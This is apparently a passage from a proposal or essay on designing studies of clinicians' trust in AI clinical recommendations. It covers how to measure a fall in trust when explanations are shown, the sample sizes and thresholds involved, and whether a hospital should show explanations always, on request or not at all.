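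A score that combines trust with other attitudes can hide a loss of trust. The main trust score in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* is the average of perceived trust, perceived transparency and the likelihood of acting on the recommendation. An explanation will probably raise perceived transparency even if it lowers trust. If transparency rose by two points, trust fell by one and the likelihood of acting stayed the same, the combined score would rise by a third of a point. The study did separately record whether clinicians accepted the recommendation.

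At the end of each session, participants fill in a longer questionnaire about their trust and distrust in the software as a whole. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), the most popular trust questionnaire in AI research is more than 20 years old and was originally designed for automation. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested it on 1,485 people who had watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than a single scale. Asking about both is also useful in practice, since the sonographers' average distrust rose by twice as much as their average trust fell.

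The same questionnaire asks how mentally demanding the session was. Using NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, would make the answers easier to compare with other studies. The software records how long each decision took. With both effort and trust measured in every session, the researchers can check whether clinicians who found explanations tiring also trusted the software less. That would help to distinguish effort from a clash with clinical judgement as the reason for lower trust, though it wouldn't prove that effort was the cause.

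Adding questions tires participants and raises the chance of a false positive. Researchers should therefore name trust in the individual predictions as the main outcome before collecting any data, and treat the other measures as secondary.

### Deciding what counts as a fall

The researchers also set the threshold for a negative response in advance, because if they chose it after seeing the results, they could make negative responses look common or rare. They count a clinician's response as negative if her average trust is at least half a point lower in her two explanation sessions than in her two prediction-only sessions. For the group that never sees explanations, they compare the middle two sessions with the first and last.

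Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a count of the people who cross it can still mislead. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* warns that a trivial change in everyone can push borderline people over the line. With the noise assumed earlier, 11% of clinicians whose trust hadn't changed would cross this threshold by chance. If explanations lowered everybody's trust by just 0.2 points, 24% would cross it. A newspaper might then report that explanations had doubled the number of clinicians who lost trust, even though all of them had reacted equally. The researchers should therefore publish the change in each clinician's trust, which takes almost no extra work.

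A clinician's trust has to fall further before the study can identify that person as a negative responder. Norbury and Seymour describe putting an interval around each person's change by adding and subtracting 1.96 times the standard deviation of changes in the control group, which is about 0.8 points in this design. A clinician whose measured trust fell by half a point might really have lost 1.3 points or gained 0.3. Only a measured fall of more than 0.8 points would rule out no change, and about a third of clinicians whose trust really fell by one point would not show a fall that large.

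Suppose that explanations lower trust by a point in 20% of clinicians and don't affect the rest. About 27% of the clinicians who switched would cross the half-point threshold, compared with 11% in the prediction-only group. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 24 percentage points. That's a modest result for a study that takes 900 hours, but it would show that some of the falls in trust were real. The spread of changes would also be about 40% wider among those who switched, and a study of this size would usually detect that.

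### Asking for reasons

After each session with explanations, every participant answers the same question in writing: "What, if anything, in the explanations changed how much you trust the software?" The wording allows for a change in either direction. If the researchers asked only those whose trust fell, they could not tell whether satisfied clinicians had the same complaints.

The researchers then show each clinician two of her own patients, the one where her trust fell most when the explanation appeared and the one where it rose most, and ask what was different. Two people who don't know anyone's ratings sort the answers into categories such as a clash with clinical judgement, doubt about the evidence, confusion and effort. The researchers could also check whether participants who complain of odd reasons lost more trust when independent clinicians had rated the explanation as odd.

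Answers like these still can't establish a cause. Collecting them would take perhaps ten minutes per clinician, and sorting them would take about as long. Their value would depend on whether the stated reasons matched the clinicians' actual behaviour.

### Eight weeks in the clinic

Clinicians' opinions of a new chart may improve or worsen as they use it, so the researchers give the software to the same 300 clinicians for eight weeks of ordinary work. They randomly assign each clinician to a version that always shows explanations, shows them when the clinician presses a button, or doesn't offer them. The software records when clinicians open it and when they open an explanation. All the clinicians rate their trust again after two, four and eight weeks.

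This stage tests whether the first reaction lasts, which experiments of an hour or less can't do. It is also the most expensive stage. The software must already be accurate enough and approved for use with real patients, and each patient needs a throat culture. Researchers can't ethically plant wrong predictions, so they would have to estimate the effect of explanations on errors from whatever errors the software happened to make.

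Some clinicians will stop using the AI tool, and they may be the ones who trust it least. If 100 clinicians have an average trust of 5 and the 20 who rate it 3 drop out, the average among those remaining is 5.5. Trust would appear to grow with experience, although nobody had changed their mind. Researchers should count dropping out as a separate result and try to get a final rating from everyone who stopped.

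### How current studies compare

The 82 user studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed had an average of 34.5 participants, so this protocol requires about nine times as many. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those 21 reported sample size as a limitation. The reviewers call such samples too small to support meaningful conclusions and recommend that researchers who can't recruit many people do a thorough interview study instead. Interviews are a sensible way to find out why people lose trust, though they can't establish how many do.

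Separate measurement is rarer than it should be. About 30 of the studies measured trust, 23 measured performance and 20 measured cognitive load, with only five of those using NASA-TLX. The reviewers also list which studies measured each property, and comparing the lists reveals how little they overlap. Five studies appear under both trust and performance. Only one, in physiotherapy, appears under trust, performance, cognitive load and the power of explanations to change decisions. (The reviewers' totals for trust vary slightly, so the lists may omit a study or two.)

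Twelve of the studies that measured trust also looked at whether explanations contained what users expected. That is encouraging because the reviewers found this property was linked to 11 others, including trust and intention to use. But it depends on the participants' own reactions, so it has the same circularity that ratings by other clinicians would avoid. Understanding was also measured poorly, since researchers mostly asked people whether they understood. Only two studies used a questionnaire to test what participants thought the model was doing.

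Most of the studies evaluated a prototype on a single occasion. One followed trust from case to case within an experiment, which is better than a single rating at the end but can't show what happens after weeks of use. The reviewers don't count how many studies had a prediction-only condition or randomised the order, though both are essential for attributing a fall in trust to the explanation. To keep studies short, they suggest recording behaviour automatically wherever possible and asking participants only about what they alone can answer.

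A team with less money could drop the eight weeks in the clinic and still learn a lot from the four sessions. If it could afford only two sessions, it should give up on identifying individuals but keep the prediction-only group, because it couldn't interpret the number of falls in trust without that group.

### Always, on request or not at all

The hospital should choose between the three versions mainly by how accurate clinicians' decisions are, because a fall in trust can be useful or harmful. If clinicians who always see explanations make more accurate decisions in the clinic, and those who lose trust do so mainly when the software is wrong, the hospital should always show explanations, even if average trust falls. The extra time would have to be acceptable, but a few seconds per patient would probably be worth it for a clear gain in accuracy.

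If explanations help some clinicians and hurt others, that would favour showing them on request. Suppose clinicians are right about 80% of patients when they see only the prediction. With explanations, 80 clinicians in 100 improve to 83%, while the other 20 lose trust in correct predictions and drop to 74%. Showing explanations to everyone gives an average of 81.2%. If the 80 open the explanations and the 20 leave them closed, the average is 82.4%.

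That gain depends on which clinicians press the button. If half the clinicians in each group opened the explanations, the average would be 80.6%, slightly worse than if everyone saw them. One participant in the HIV study expected to open explanations mainly when they disagreed with the software, which is some reason for concern. If the clinicians most likely to reject good advice are also the most likely to open the explanation, a button would do little to protect them. The eight weeks in the clinic would test this directly, since one group has the button and the software records who uses it.

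The hospital should leave explanations out if they make decisions worse overall, for instance by leading clinicians to reject more correct predictions or to accept wrong ones because the charts look sensible. Developers could still use the charts to look for faults in the model. If decisions are equally accurate with and without explanations, the choice depends on time and preference. Ten extra seconds for each of 40 patients would add nearly seven minutes to a clinician's day, so the hospital should probably show the prediction alone and offer the button to clinicians who want it.
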